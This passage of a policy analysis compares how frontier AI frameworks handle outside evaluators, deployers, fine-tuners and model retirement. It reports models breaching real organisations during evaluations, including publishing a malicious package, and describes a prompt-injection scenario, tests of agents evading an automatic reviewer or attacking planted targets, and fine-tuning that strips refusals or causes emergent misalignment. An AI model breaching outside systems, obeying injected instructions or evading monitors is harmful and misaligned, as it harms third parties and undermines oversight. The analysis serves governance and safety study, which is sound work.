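
Anthropic is most specific about the organisations that review its work. It must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the published version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. Anthropic will ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must keep certain information confidential but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review.

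Anthropic will also commission an outside organisation about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer will not assess whether following them made Anthropic's models safer.

OpenAI promises less. Its Preparedness Framework provides for third-party tests of a model's capabilities only if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The framework sets similar conditions for outside tests of safeguards. Google DeepMind involves external parties where "required or appropriate". Either company could go a year without outside testing and still comply with its framework.

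These provisions treat evaluators as a check on the developer and include much less about evaluators as suppliers that can make mistakes. The incidents of summer 2026 showed that testing can harm people outside the company. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some dating back to April. One model had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 systems had run it, which amounted to a supply-chain attack on their owners.

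Responsibility for such an incident depends partly on who built and configured the test environment. If the developer did, the failure is internal and a policy on suppliers would not have prevented it. If an outside testing company did, the developer needed an agreement on who would isolate the environment, who would monitor the test, and who would pay for the damage. In either case the developer supplied the model, so it would be hard to justify leaving the victims to work out which company to contact.

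The delays in finding and disclosing these incidents are also troubling. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on July 30, more than two months after the end of April. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Two months earlier, OpenAI had stated in its Frontier Governance Framework that it ran models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections by default.

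Both companies changed their practices afterwards. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The halt may have been prudent, but it shows how a failure in one kind of test can temporarily leave a developer without a safety check.

Read literally, Govern 6.2 would have required little in these cases. A test environment is usually neither third-party data nor a third-party AI system, and the organisations the models reached were not suppliers to the test. The actions in the Generative AI Profile would still have been useful if the developers had applied them more broadly. The developers could have named the person responsible for responding, rehearsed an escape from the test environment, and required any testing partner to report any escape within hours. A developer would also need a way to warn outsiders whose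 systems its model has entered, which NIST doesn't suggest under Govern 6.2.

### Deep access for METR

In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, much deeper access than outside testers usually get. According to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology news site, six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic's staff can share almost anything with them except user data, legal information and details of the models' architecture. METR will publish an analysis that may cover risk levels, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand.

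The arrangement goes well beyond the minimum in version 3.4, which requires only that an outside reviewer see a Risk Report in certain circumstances. METR's staff can look for problems that Anthropic didn't think to write down. They would have a reasonable chance of finding out if Anthropic used a poorly secured cloud host or ignored a warning from a data vendor.

But it also creates a new supplier risk for Anthropic. Six people from another organisation will know a great deal about the weaknesses of Anthropic's models and safeguards, which makes their laptops and email accounts attractive targets. Withholding user data and architecture limits what a thief could take, but it doesn't protect a list of ways to get past the safeguards, which could be among the most dangerous information an evaluator has.

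Anthropic could also come to depend on METR's judgement and timetable. It acknowledges in version 3.4 that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this kind of review. If METR lost its funding, suffered a breach or fell behind, Anthropic would have to choose between delaying a model and releasing it without the review. Version 3.4 has a 30-day target for reviewers' comments but no provision for a reviewer missing it. OpenAI has also said it will let third parties evaluate its models. If several developers use the same few evaluators, one breach could expose all of those developers.

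The usual remedy for depending on one supplier is to add a second. Anthropic has approached other possible evaluators, including Accenture, SecureBio, Faculty and Hugging Face, and Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic will sort evaluators into three tiers with different access and publication rights. An evaluator from a lower tier might not be able to replace METR at short notice. Choosing Hugging Face would also raise a security concern, because OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems only three months earlier. A sensible contract would cover how each evaluator stores what it learns, how quickly it must report a breach, and whether a release waits if its review is late.

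None of this is a good reason to keep evaluators out. An evaluator that sees no sensitive information poses little risk to the developer, but it can't check very much.

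## Do frontier frameworks cover the companies that deploy the model?

Before each release, Anthropic and OpenAI decide whether their safeguards are strong enough for everyone who will use the model, including people who reach it through a product another company deploys. Their frontier frameworks are mostly about that decision. Anthropic puts most of what it expects from deployers in its usage policy, and OpenAI assigns them no duties in its Frontier Governance Framework. This leaves a gap because some safeguards work only if the deployer runs them.

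### Who runs which safeguard

Refusal training is part of the model, while filters, monitoring and access limits are applied outside it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, notes that deployers may also want to run classifiers and monitor their own users.

How much responsibility a deployer has depends on how it accesses the model. It can send requests to the developer's service, buy access from a cloud platform that hosts the model, or download an open-weight model and run it itself. The table describes the usual arrangements, which a contract can change.

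| Safeguard | Developer's service | Cloud platform | Deployer's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Developer | Developer | Developer, but the deployer can remove it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer, and the deployer can add more | Developer or platform, depending on their contract, and the deployer can add more | Deployer |
| Monitoring for misuse | Developer sees the traffic, deployer knows the users | Platform handles the traffic, developer sees what the contract allows | Deployer |
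| Cutting off access | Developer | Platform, or the developer under its terms | Nobody outside the deployer |
| Limits on an agent's files and tools | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

Even on its own service, a developer may see a request without knowing who wrote it. If a bank's assistant has 50,000 users, their questions may all arrive through the bank's account. When a user asks for help building a bomb, the developer can block the answer, but only the bank can tell which customer asked, unless it sends the developer an identifier for each user. But the bank can't see that somebody is sending similar requests through other companies' products.

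Deployers can also weaken a safeguard without meaning to. The Frontier Model Forum says removing dangerous knowledge from a model's training data may not help if somebody supplies that knowledge along with the request. Many deployers supply documents with every request, as the claims company does with its past claims. A laboratory that does the same with its own virus research may give the model the material the developer removed. The developer tested the model without those documents, so the test results may not apply to the laboratory's product.

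The cloud column is the hardest for an outsider to fill in. Anthropic has dropped its clause on partners' environments, so a bank that buys Claude through a cloud platform has to check its contract or ask to find out which company runs the filters and which reads the alerts.

### Framework text on deployers

OpenAI's main commitment in its Preparedness Framework covers its own release decisions. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches a High capability threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations. The commitment protects the bank's customers from some of the worst risks without any action by the bank, but it doesn't help the bank decide what to do itself.

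OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that its safeguards take account of a model's "release and distribution strategy". That could mean stronger filters for some distribution routes than for others, but OpenAI doesn't elaborate. The section on who is responsible for managing risk names two OpenAI companies, one American and one Irish, but no customers or cloud hosts. OpenAI will report incidents to the authorities where the law requires it and will consider whether other outreach is advisable. It might therefore notify a deployer whose product was involved, but it doesn't promise to. On the four-point scale, this is coverage in another company document, though the coverage is vague.

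Anthropic has narrowed its policy over time. In an earlier version, it defined its deployment standards as measures to ensure safe use by customers, other outside users and its own staff. In the current policy, Anthropic says it concentrates on catastrophic risks, that the policy is not meant to be comprehensive, and that its usage policy and societal impacts research address other concerns. Version 3.4 still counts deployment partnerships among the major contracts that the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews.

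This division is defensible. An insurer that wrongly rejects a claim because of a model's mistake harms somebody but doesn't cause a catastrophe, and a policy that covered both kinds of harm would be very long. The division works less well when a deployer's choices affect a catastrophic risk, for example when a laboratory connects a model to equipment that makes DNA. The developer's argument that the risk is acceptable then depends partly on what the laboratory does.

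These judgements don't carry over to Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models and also host other companies' models on their cloud platforms. A frontier framework normally covers the developer's own models, so when Amazon hosts Claude, the relevant assessment of dangerous capabilities is Anthropic's, but Amazon controls the servers and has the contract with the customer. A good framework for Amazon's own models would not by itself show that customer who is watching for misuse of Claude.

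### Anthropic's usage policy of October 2026

Anthropic published a new *Usage Policy* on October 8, 2026, effective November 12. It applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including companies that get Claude through a cloud provider or an authorised reseller, and the end users of products built on Claude. Anthropic monitors for violations and may warn users, slow down their access or end it.

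Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but one may mean a lot of work for deployers. The previous year's *Usage Policy update* said that the rules on human oversight and disclosure for high-risk uses applied only when the model's output was consumer-facing, and not between businesses. The new rules apply to anyone who uses Claude to make recommendations about individuals in areas such as medicine, credit, housing, employment and insurance.

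Suppose the claims company from the earlier example uses Claude. The adjusters who read its assistant's suggestions work for the insurers. Under the 2025 wording, the company could have argued that this was one business serving another. Under the new wording, Anthropic treats deciding the outcome of an insurance claim as high-risk. A qualified person with authority to change the suggestion must meaningfully review it before the insurer acts on it, and the claimant must be told clearly that AI helped to produce it.

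The company had planned to approve small claims without an adjuster. Anthropic allows this, where the law permits, if the insurer pays the claim in full. A reduced payment doesn't qualify, so an assistant's offer of £400 on a £500 claim needs human review.

The claims company can't carry out these duties alone, because it has no contact with the claimants and doesn't employ the adjusters. It would have to write the duties into its contracts with insurers and rely on them to comply. Anthropic is even further removed. It may be able to see the request and Claude's answer, but it can't see whether the adjuster thought about the answer before approving it.

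The policy also makes deployers answerable for users they barely know. The law firm Marks & Clerk warns in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) that a company with a customer-facing chatbot may be exposed to its users' behaviour, and advises such companies to check whether their terms of use cover it. The risk is greatest for a company whose customers all share one account with Anthropic, since suspending that account would cut them all off.

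Anthropic adds a broad rule for agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text. Users must ensure that the agents they build or deploy comply with the policy, including when those agents act through tools, browsers and connected systems. The rule has no exception for actions that the deployer neither requested nor foresaw. Anthropic had far better access to its models than a customer has, yet it did not foresee that they would breach three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. It seems too much to expect a forty-person insurance software company to be better at foreseeing what its agents will do.

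### Customers with weaker safeguards

A request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether the sender wants to fix the program or break into it. If a developer blocks all such requests, defenders can't use the model for this work either. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore offer some customers a model with fewer restrictions, and how safe this is depends heavily on the customer.

OpenAI's Astra is the most important case, because it is the first model the company has placed at its Critical threshold for cyber capability. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 1, 2026) says that advanced cybersecurity work would be opened first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The version for everyone else refuses more requests. In OpenAI's own test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while the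 earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI relies on classifiers and later investigation to catch what gets through.

OpenAI also applies a stricter tier to accounts it considers higher risk. It makes the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests for these accounts and gives its monitoring systems more context so they can catch misuse that might not be visible in one conversation.

That announcement did not explain what a company must prove to join Daybreak Blue, but OpenAI's earlier programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives some idea of the likely checks. SQ Magazine reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was granting access through tiers of identity verification for individuals, businesses and researchers. By April, according to TestingCatalog, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. It had also added higher tiers linked to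 authentication and a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer legitimate security requests.

Identity checks are useful against an attacker who invents a company, but they do less about a real company with a careless administrator. A thief who takes over a verified account gets the weaker safeguards that OpenAI meant for its owner. For a model like Astra, a sensible programme would also set conditions on how customers protect their accounts, which employees may use them, and how quickly customers must report a theft.

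The Preparedness Framework's general test is whether OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI announced separately which groups would get access and in what order. This lets OpenAI admit more defenders quickly as its safeguards improve, but makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a particular expansion was consistent with the framework.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Its usage policy mentions a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which customers can apply for adjusted safeguards. Each programme has its own eligibility criteria. Anthropic may also agree different use limits with some government customers if it judges that the contract and the safeguards adequately address the potential harms.

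### Who should have the final say over an agent?

Deployers have a good argument for governing their own use of a model. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares two candidates for final authority over what an AI system does inside an organisation. One is the developer, which understands the model's abilities and failures best. The other is the organisation that authorises an action and bears the consequences.

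Wang prefers the second for ordinary business decisions. A developer doesn't know a customer's contracts, local regulations or approval chain, or how much damage a particular action could do. Wang calls giving it the last word anyway "authority without consequence". He still wants developers to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. He also finds that the AI RMF leans strongly towards deployers, because NIST addresses organisations that use AI and lets them set their own risk tolerance.

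Wang, who works for a company, is defending a type of system he proposed himself, in which each action carries its own record of approval and proof. His argument is also weak where it cites the declining transparency of developers as a reason to give deployers more authority. If developers disclose less, deployers know less about the models they are supposed to govern. A company can have the authority to approve an action without knowing how likely the model is to do something else.

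An agent with access to a company's records is a good test of both positions. Suppose the claims company lets its assistant open customers' files, email claimants and enter payments. In an attack called prompt injection, a claimant uploads a letter with hidden instructions for the agent to send another customer's medical report to an outside address.

The developer can train the model to ignore such instructions, but if that fails, the developer's filters may not help. An email with a medical report attached is normal for an insurer, and the developer doesn't know which addresses belong to which claimants. The claims company does, and it can restrict the agent to the current claim's file and the email address on record. The case for having the deployer set these limits is very strong, because neither requires knowledge of the weights and both would still work if the developer replaced the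 model.

If the payment system rejects a payment above the agent's limit, the agent could stop and ask for help, or it could look for a staff password in an old file and try again. The company can keep passwords out of the files and log what the agent does. It would also like to know how often the model tries to get around such limits, but the developer has much better evidence about that.

OpenAI has tested something close to it. In one evaluation, an automatic reviewer had just rejected an action by Astra during ordinary office work. Astra could stop, look for a safer alternative, retry a similar command or exploit a poor configuration to get around the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to get around it. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per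 cent of the tests, and Astra in none.

OpenAI ran the hacking test without its normal cyber safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't switch off. A claims company choosing between the two models would want to know the results, but a model that cheats on nearly impossible hacking tasks may behave quite well when it processes windscreen claims. The company would still need to test the agent on its own work, with a fake password in one of the files.

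So deployers do lack information about how a model tends to behave, but that reply is much less convincing about which files an agent should be able to open. Most of the practical difficulty is in getting the developer's knowledge to the deployer in time. Some laws now require developers to inform the companies that build on their models. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says the company publishes details of its risk assessments when a model launches, but those reports cover severe risks, not insurance payments.

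A deployer can also lose control of a task without doing anything wrong. OpenAI runs a monitor on Astra that stops actions it identifies as potentially unauthorised, and warns that the monitor may sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks that have no obvious connection with cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may get a chance to review the action before continuing. When a company's own software reaches Astra through the application programming interface (API), the task stops without that chance.

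If that happens after the agent has entered a payment but before it has written to the claimant, the claims company has to find out which steps are complete and finish the rest by hand. This is close to what Wang complains about, since OpenAI stops the task and the insurer's customer waits for the letter. But letting every OpenAI customer override the monitor would be a mistake, because some are attackers and others have an agent that an attacker has taken over. It would be better for OpenAI to tell the company which action triggered the stop, and for the company to build an agent that can resume safely.

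A deployer also has to check whether anybody is monitoring its agent. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, which leaves some external ones out. If the claims company ran an open-weight model on its own servers, no developer would interrupt a payment halfway through. But nobody would notice the agent using a stolen password either, unless the company had built its own monitor.

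## Do frontier frameworks cover those who fine-tune the model?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the developer's assessment of the original model may no longer apply. Frontier frameworks are clearest about what a developer should test before letting others modify a model. They contain much less about the modified models.

### What fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusal training. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that a handful of harmful examples could do this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted and let customers fine-tune. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets could weaken refusals too.

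OpenAI replaced that model long ago, but the weakness remains. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), researchers who propose new defences often claim that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack these defences, even the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps, each of which is one small adjustment of the weights.

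Fine-tuning can also make a model more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study of fine-tuning and other changes to finished models, such as adding tools. Most of these changes raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A model that was below a capability threshold when its developer tested it could therefore cross the threshold later, at a price many more organisations can afford.

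The change may also spread well beyond the task the fine-tuner intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. The effect disappeared when the examples were changed so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later reproduced the effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, in models as small as 500 million parameters.

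The researchers chose questions that would show the effect, so 20 per cent is not an estimate of how often the model would behave this way in everyday use. But a company that fine-tunes on a dataset full of bad advice might get similar behaviour by accident, and it wouldn't find out if it tested the model only on the task it was fine-tuned for.

### Hosted fine-tuning and open weights

When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's service, the developer keeps the weights. It can screen the training data, test the modified model before switching it on, monitor the traffic and close the account. Williams and colleagues note that many developers already claim to monitor their customers, and that some limit how much fine-tuning a customer can do.

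Screening can miss harmful training data that a customer has disguised. Williams and colleagues describe a study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service until it followed harmful instructions. A developer therefore needs to test the modified model and monitor its use, as well as screen the data. Because the model still runs on the developer's servers, the developer can still catch a problem that screening missed.

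Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot intervene when others fine-tune the model, because it cannot see them do it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

If one capable person removes a model's safeguards and publishes the modified weights, everyone else can download a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. This weakens the reassurance in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. The report presents highly motivated attackers as the greater concern.

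### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

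The researchers trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. OpenAI's refusal training therefore offered almost no protection against an attacker who could fine-tune the model, and the risk depended on what the model could do. For this reason, they trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking puzzles.

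They compared the results with o3, which OpenAI hosted and had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's biology tests except one, on which it scored one point higher. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that also had a browser.

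The cybersecurity training barely helped. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Neither version, nor o3, could break into a simulated computer network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the larger gpt-oss model did not reach High in either field, even after this fine-tuning. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

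This is good evidence about gpt-oss, because OpenAI used its best training methods and published scores that outsiders could compare with other models' scores. But the researchers acknowledged that their training sets were small and their tools fairly simple, so a real attacker might get more capability out of the model. They also did not try adding back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

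The comparison with other open-weight models is uneven in the opposite direction. The researchers did not fine-tune those models for harm, so they probably underestimated how dangerous the models already were and overstated how big a step gpt-oss was. Small steps by many developers can still add up, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach High without any single release appearing to matter much.

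### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Refusal training leaves the model's dangerous knowledge in place. A developer can instead filter the training text to try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether this would stop a fine-tuner.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on all the available text, and the others on text from which they had removed documents containing terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but much worse on biology questions that could indicate dangerous knowledge.

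The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after their initial training.

The researchers also fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which did not increase the models' knowledge of dangerous biology. The same harmless fine-tuning soon undid circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material. A company that fine-tunes a model for harmless purposes may therefore remove some safeguards without meaning to or noticing.

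The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the request, as the laboratory in the earlier example did with its virus research. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information. The experiment was also limited. The models were not meant to compete with leading ones, the questions tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack, and each fine-tuning attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

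OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training the model, but Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. This may be because halving a dataset leaves plenty to learn from. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering's results may depend heavily on how developers do it.

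*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether filtering makes a model resist fine-tuning at all. Its experiments reproduced the apparent resistance in an unfiltered model, with little effort, by changing the mathematical form of the model's weights. If that finding holds up, filtering may contribute little or nothing to the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured, though the original model would still lack the filtered information.

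One problem is that researchers have tested their defences against different attacks and measured success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) attempts to provide a common test, covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of attack. Until developers agree on something like it, a frontier framework's promise to use "tamper-resistant" safeguards would be hard to check.

### Framework text on fine-tuning and open releases

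OpenAI comes close to a specific commitment. Its Preparedness Framework applies again when a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights, makes the earlier assessment out of date. OpenAI also says there that its tests should reflect the access an attacker will have, such as the ability to fine-tune a model whose weights it will release. OpenAI decides when an assessment is out of date, but an outsider could at least ask whether it ran the tests for a particular open release, as OpenAI has disclosed for gpt-oss.

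All of this happens before the handover. If a customer's fine-tuning unexpectedly makes a hosted model better at biology, OpenAI might notice through its monitoring, but the clause doesn't require it to test each customer's version.

Anthropic used to have a rule that partly dealt with improvements to a model after its original training. Under version 2.2 of its policy, six months of fine-tuning was enough to trigger a full new assessment, according to a comparison of the frameworks in force in late 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. The rule helped with gradual improvement but did not check any particular customer's version. Now that the policy has been rewritten, Anthropic's Risk Reports are the natural place for it to explain what a fine-tuner could do with its models.

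According to the same comparison, which covered version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, monitoring after release may lead the company to update its argument that a model is safe. That could work for a model on Google's servers, but it is much less useful for Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models.

Technical reports on open-weight models rarely fill this gap. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, one from each of ten organisations. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of the effects of tampering with the weights. Google's report on Gemma 3, Microsoft's on Phi-4 and NVIDIA's on Nemotron-Nano had at least a few sentences on selecting safe training data, but nothing on tampering. Casper and colleagues caution that the developers may have done tests they didn't report. Some of the models are small, and their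 developers may have thought a worst-case test unnecessary, but they could have explained this in a sentence.

Meta has released many open-weight models, so its promises matter more than most. In version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, from July 2025, Meta said that its choice of safeguards would depend on the model's capabilities and release plans. It gave examples, including filters against misuse and a staged release, but did not commit to a fixed set. This rates as a general statement on the four-point scale. Meta also did not say what would replace the filters for a model that people can download.

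Meta now has a newer document, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites the second version of Meta's document as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. This gap makes testing before release more important, since Meta may not learn about a dangerous modification in time to respond.

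The framework by Tse and colleagues covers fine-tuning in the most detail. They wrote it for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found no public safety framework from Z.AI, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers:

- simulate malicious fine-tuning and other tampering before releasing the weights, and give auditors full access to the model
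- judge the model by what a well-resourced fine-tuner could get out of it
- set capability thresholds lower than for a hosted model, because nobody can monitor users or exclude dangerous ones
- suspend a release if the model crosses a red line, and use staged or restricted access if the risk is tolerable only with safeguards

The lower threshold is sensible, but a developer could easily count the same danger twice. If it has already tested a version of the model fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible, lowering the threshold to allow for fine-tuning again would be excessive. The developer would still have reason to lower the threshold somewhat, because it can't cut off an attacker's access after release. Tse and colleagues leave the size of the adjustment to the developer's overall judgement, which also takes into account how well society could withstand the harm.

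They recommend retesting after a material change to the training data or methods, the model's tools or how the developer releases it. The developer makes most of these changes itself. For modifications by others, they suggest monitoring the versions that appear on public sites and watching for misuse of similar hosted models. If a released model turns out to be too dangerous, developers, hosting sites and defenders can only try to limit the damage, since nobody can recall the weights.

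This is only a general policy statement, because Z.AI helped write recommendations without binding itself to follow them. Its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is better evidence of its practice. Tse and colleagues report that selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

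### Should the law apply to fine-tuners?

A frontier framework binds only the company that adopts it, so it cannot impose duties on anyone else who downloads a model. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI consider whether legislators should regulate fine-tuners directly or require the original developers to manage the risk.

There are many fine-tuners, which makes it difficult to regulate them directly. Williams and colleagues cite a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Over 1,000 organisations used Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models in early 2023, and over 18,000 did by the end of the year. A duty on all fine-tuners would burden small companies most, and the regulator would struggle to enforce it.

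They therefore propose a narrow rule in case direct regulation becomes necessary. It would apply only to someone who modifies an already regulated model and either knowingly or intentionally alters its safeguards significantly, or has other reason to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer or the large amount of compute involved. EU law also uses compute to identify fine-tuners with duties of their own. Anyone covered would have to register and show either that the risk had not become unacceptable or that they had dealt with it.

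Suppose the claims company from the earlier example downloads a regulated open-weight model and fine-tunes it on past claims to write summaries in the format insurers prefer. The company would normally fall outside the rule, which seems right, because it isn't trying to change the safeguards and has no obvious reason to expect a catastrophe from summarising car accidents.

But under this rule, a cautious developer could attach to every model a warning that any fine-tuning might create an unacceptable risk, giving thousands of harmless fine-tuners a reason to worry. The word "knowingly" also gives the claims company a reason not to test its model. If it finds that the refusals have weakened, it may have to register or retrain, but without testing it can say it didn't know.

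This problem would be smaller if a company that finds weakened refusals could repair them, or restrict the model to its own staff, without registering. The original developer could supply a short test for weakened refusals. Williams and colleagues already suggest, as voluntary guidance, that developers provide tests for modified models and explain which changes are likely to be dangerous.

Someone who fine-tunes the same model to answer questions about biological weapons clearly meets the conditions of the rule, but is unlikely to register. The rule would work better against a company that openly sells an "uncensored" model, because a regulator could find the company and order it to stop. The rule would also prevent a developer from avoiding its own obligations by setting up a subsidiary to do the dangerous fine-tuning, a loophole that Williams and colleagues identify in rules that cover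 only the original developer.

Rules for the original developer work well against the same attacker if the fine-tuning happens on the developer's servers, because the developer can inspect the data and cut off access. With open weights, the rules work only before release. The developer can filter the training data, run a worst-case test like OpenAI's, and keep the weights private if the result is bad. These measures are strong because they work without finding the attacker or getting the attacker to cooperate.

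They could also burden harmless users. If a developer is legally responsible for whatever fine-tuners do, it may be safest to prohibit fine-tuning or stop releasing weights, and the claims company would lose a useful tool because of somebody else's crime. Close monitoring of hosted fine-tuning might also lead the developer to store the company's claim files for longer than the company wants. A duty to test for foreseeable modifications is easier to defend than responsibility for every modification.

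*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, offers a principle for dividing the work. Its adaptation of Govern 2.1 recommends that an organisation take responsibility for a risk if it has enough information and capability to do something constructive about it, or substantially more than others in the chain. The developer of a frontier model can afford to find out what an attacker with a million dollars could do with it. The claims company can't, but it knows what it fine-tuned the model on and who uses it, so it is better placed to check whether its own version still refuses dangerous requests.

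Williams and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They expect regulation of the original developers to be necessary, and would monitor actual harm before deciding whether to regulate fine-tuners as well. They found few verified cases in which modifying a model caused concrete harm, partly because the link is hard to prove. The abuse images that Casper and colleagues describe are serious evidence of such harm, though they come from image generators rather than the language models that most frontier frameworks cover.

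## What does safe retirement require, and do frontier frameworks plan for it?

A company that fine-tunes a hosted model loses its version if the developer retires the original. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as the base model, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for software developers. For companies that use a hosted model, fine-tuned or not, a retirement is safe if they hear about it in time to move their work elsewhere and can still explain afterwards what the old model did.

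### The NIST provisions

Govern 1.7 covers phasing out AI systems safely, without increasing risk or making the organisation less trustworthy. In the Playbook, NIST warns that deleting a system indiscriminately can create risks, since a regulator may require records of it or an investigator may need to examine it later. NIST suggests a decommissioning policy that covers:

- the concerns of users and communities, and damage to the organisation's reputation
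- business continuity and financial risk
- the systems that supply the retired system and those that depend on it
- legal requirements, such as rules on keeping data
- possible legal, regulatory, security or forensic investigations
- migration to a replacement, if there should be one

The policy would also set where the organisation stores retired systems and for how long, though NIST doesn't suggest a period. It would cover anything else needed to understand or run the old system, such as its predictions, the explanations for them, and usernames and passwords. A stored password that still works on a live system gives an attacker an easy way in, so an organisation could keep the passwords that open the archive and cancel the rest.

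An organisation can't retire a system properly if it doesn't know who uses it. Govern 1.6 therefore covers an inventory of AI systems, where staff can quickly look up details such as how many people a model affects. NIST prefers an inventory of every system, or at least of the high-risk ones. The Generative AI Profile suggests recording which version of an underlying model each system uses and how the organisation accesses it. But NIST also allows exemptions for generative AI embedded in other software, and those uses are the most likely to surprise people. The claims company's helpdesk software, for example, might rely on the same model as its claims assistant, even though nobody at the company chose that model for the helpdesk.

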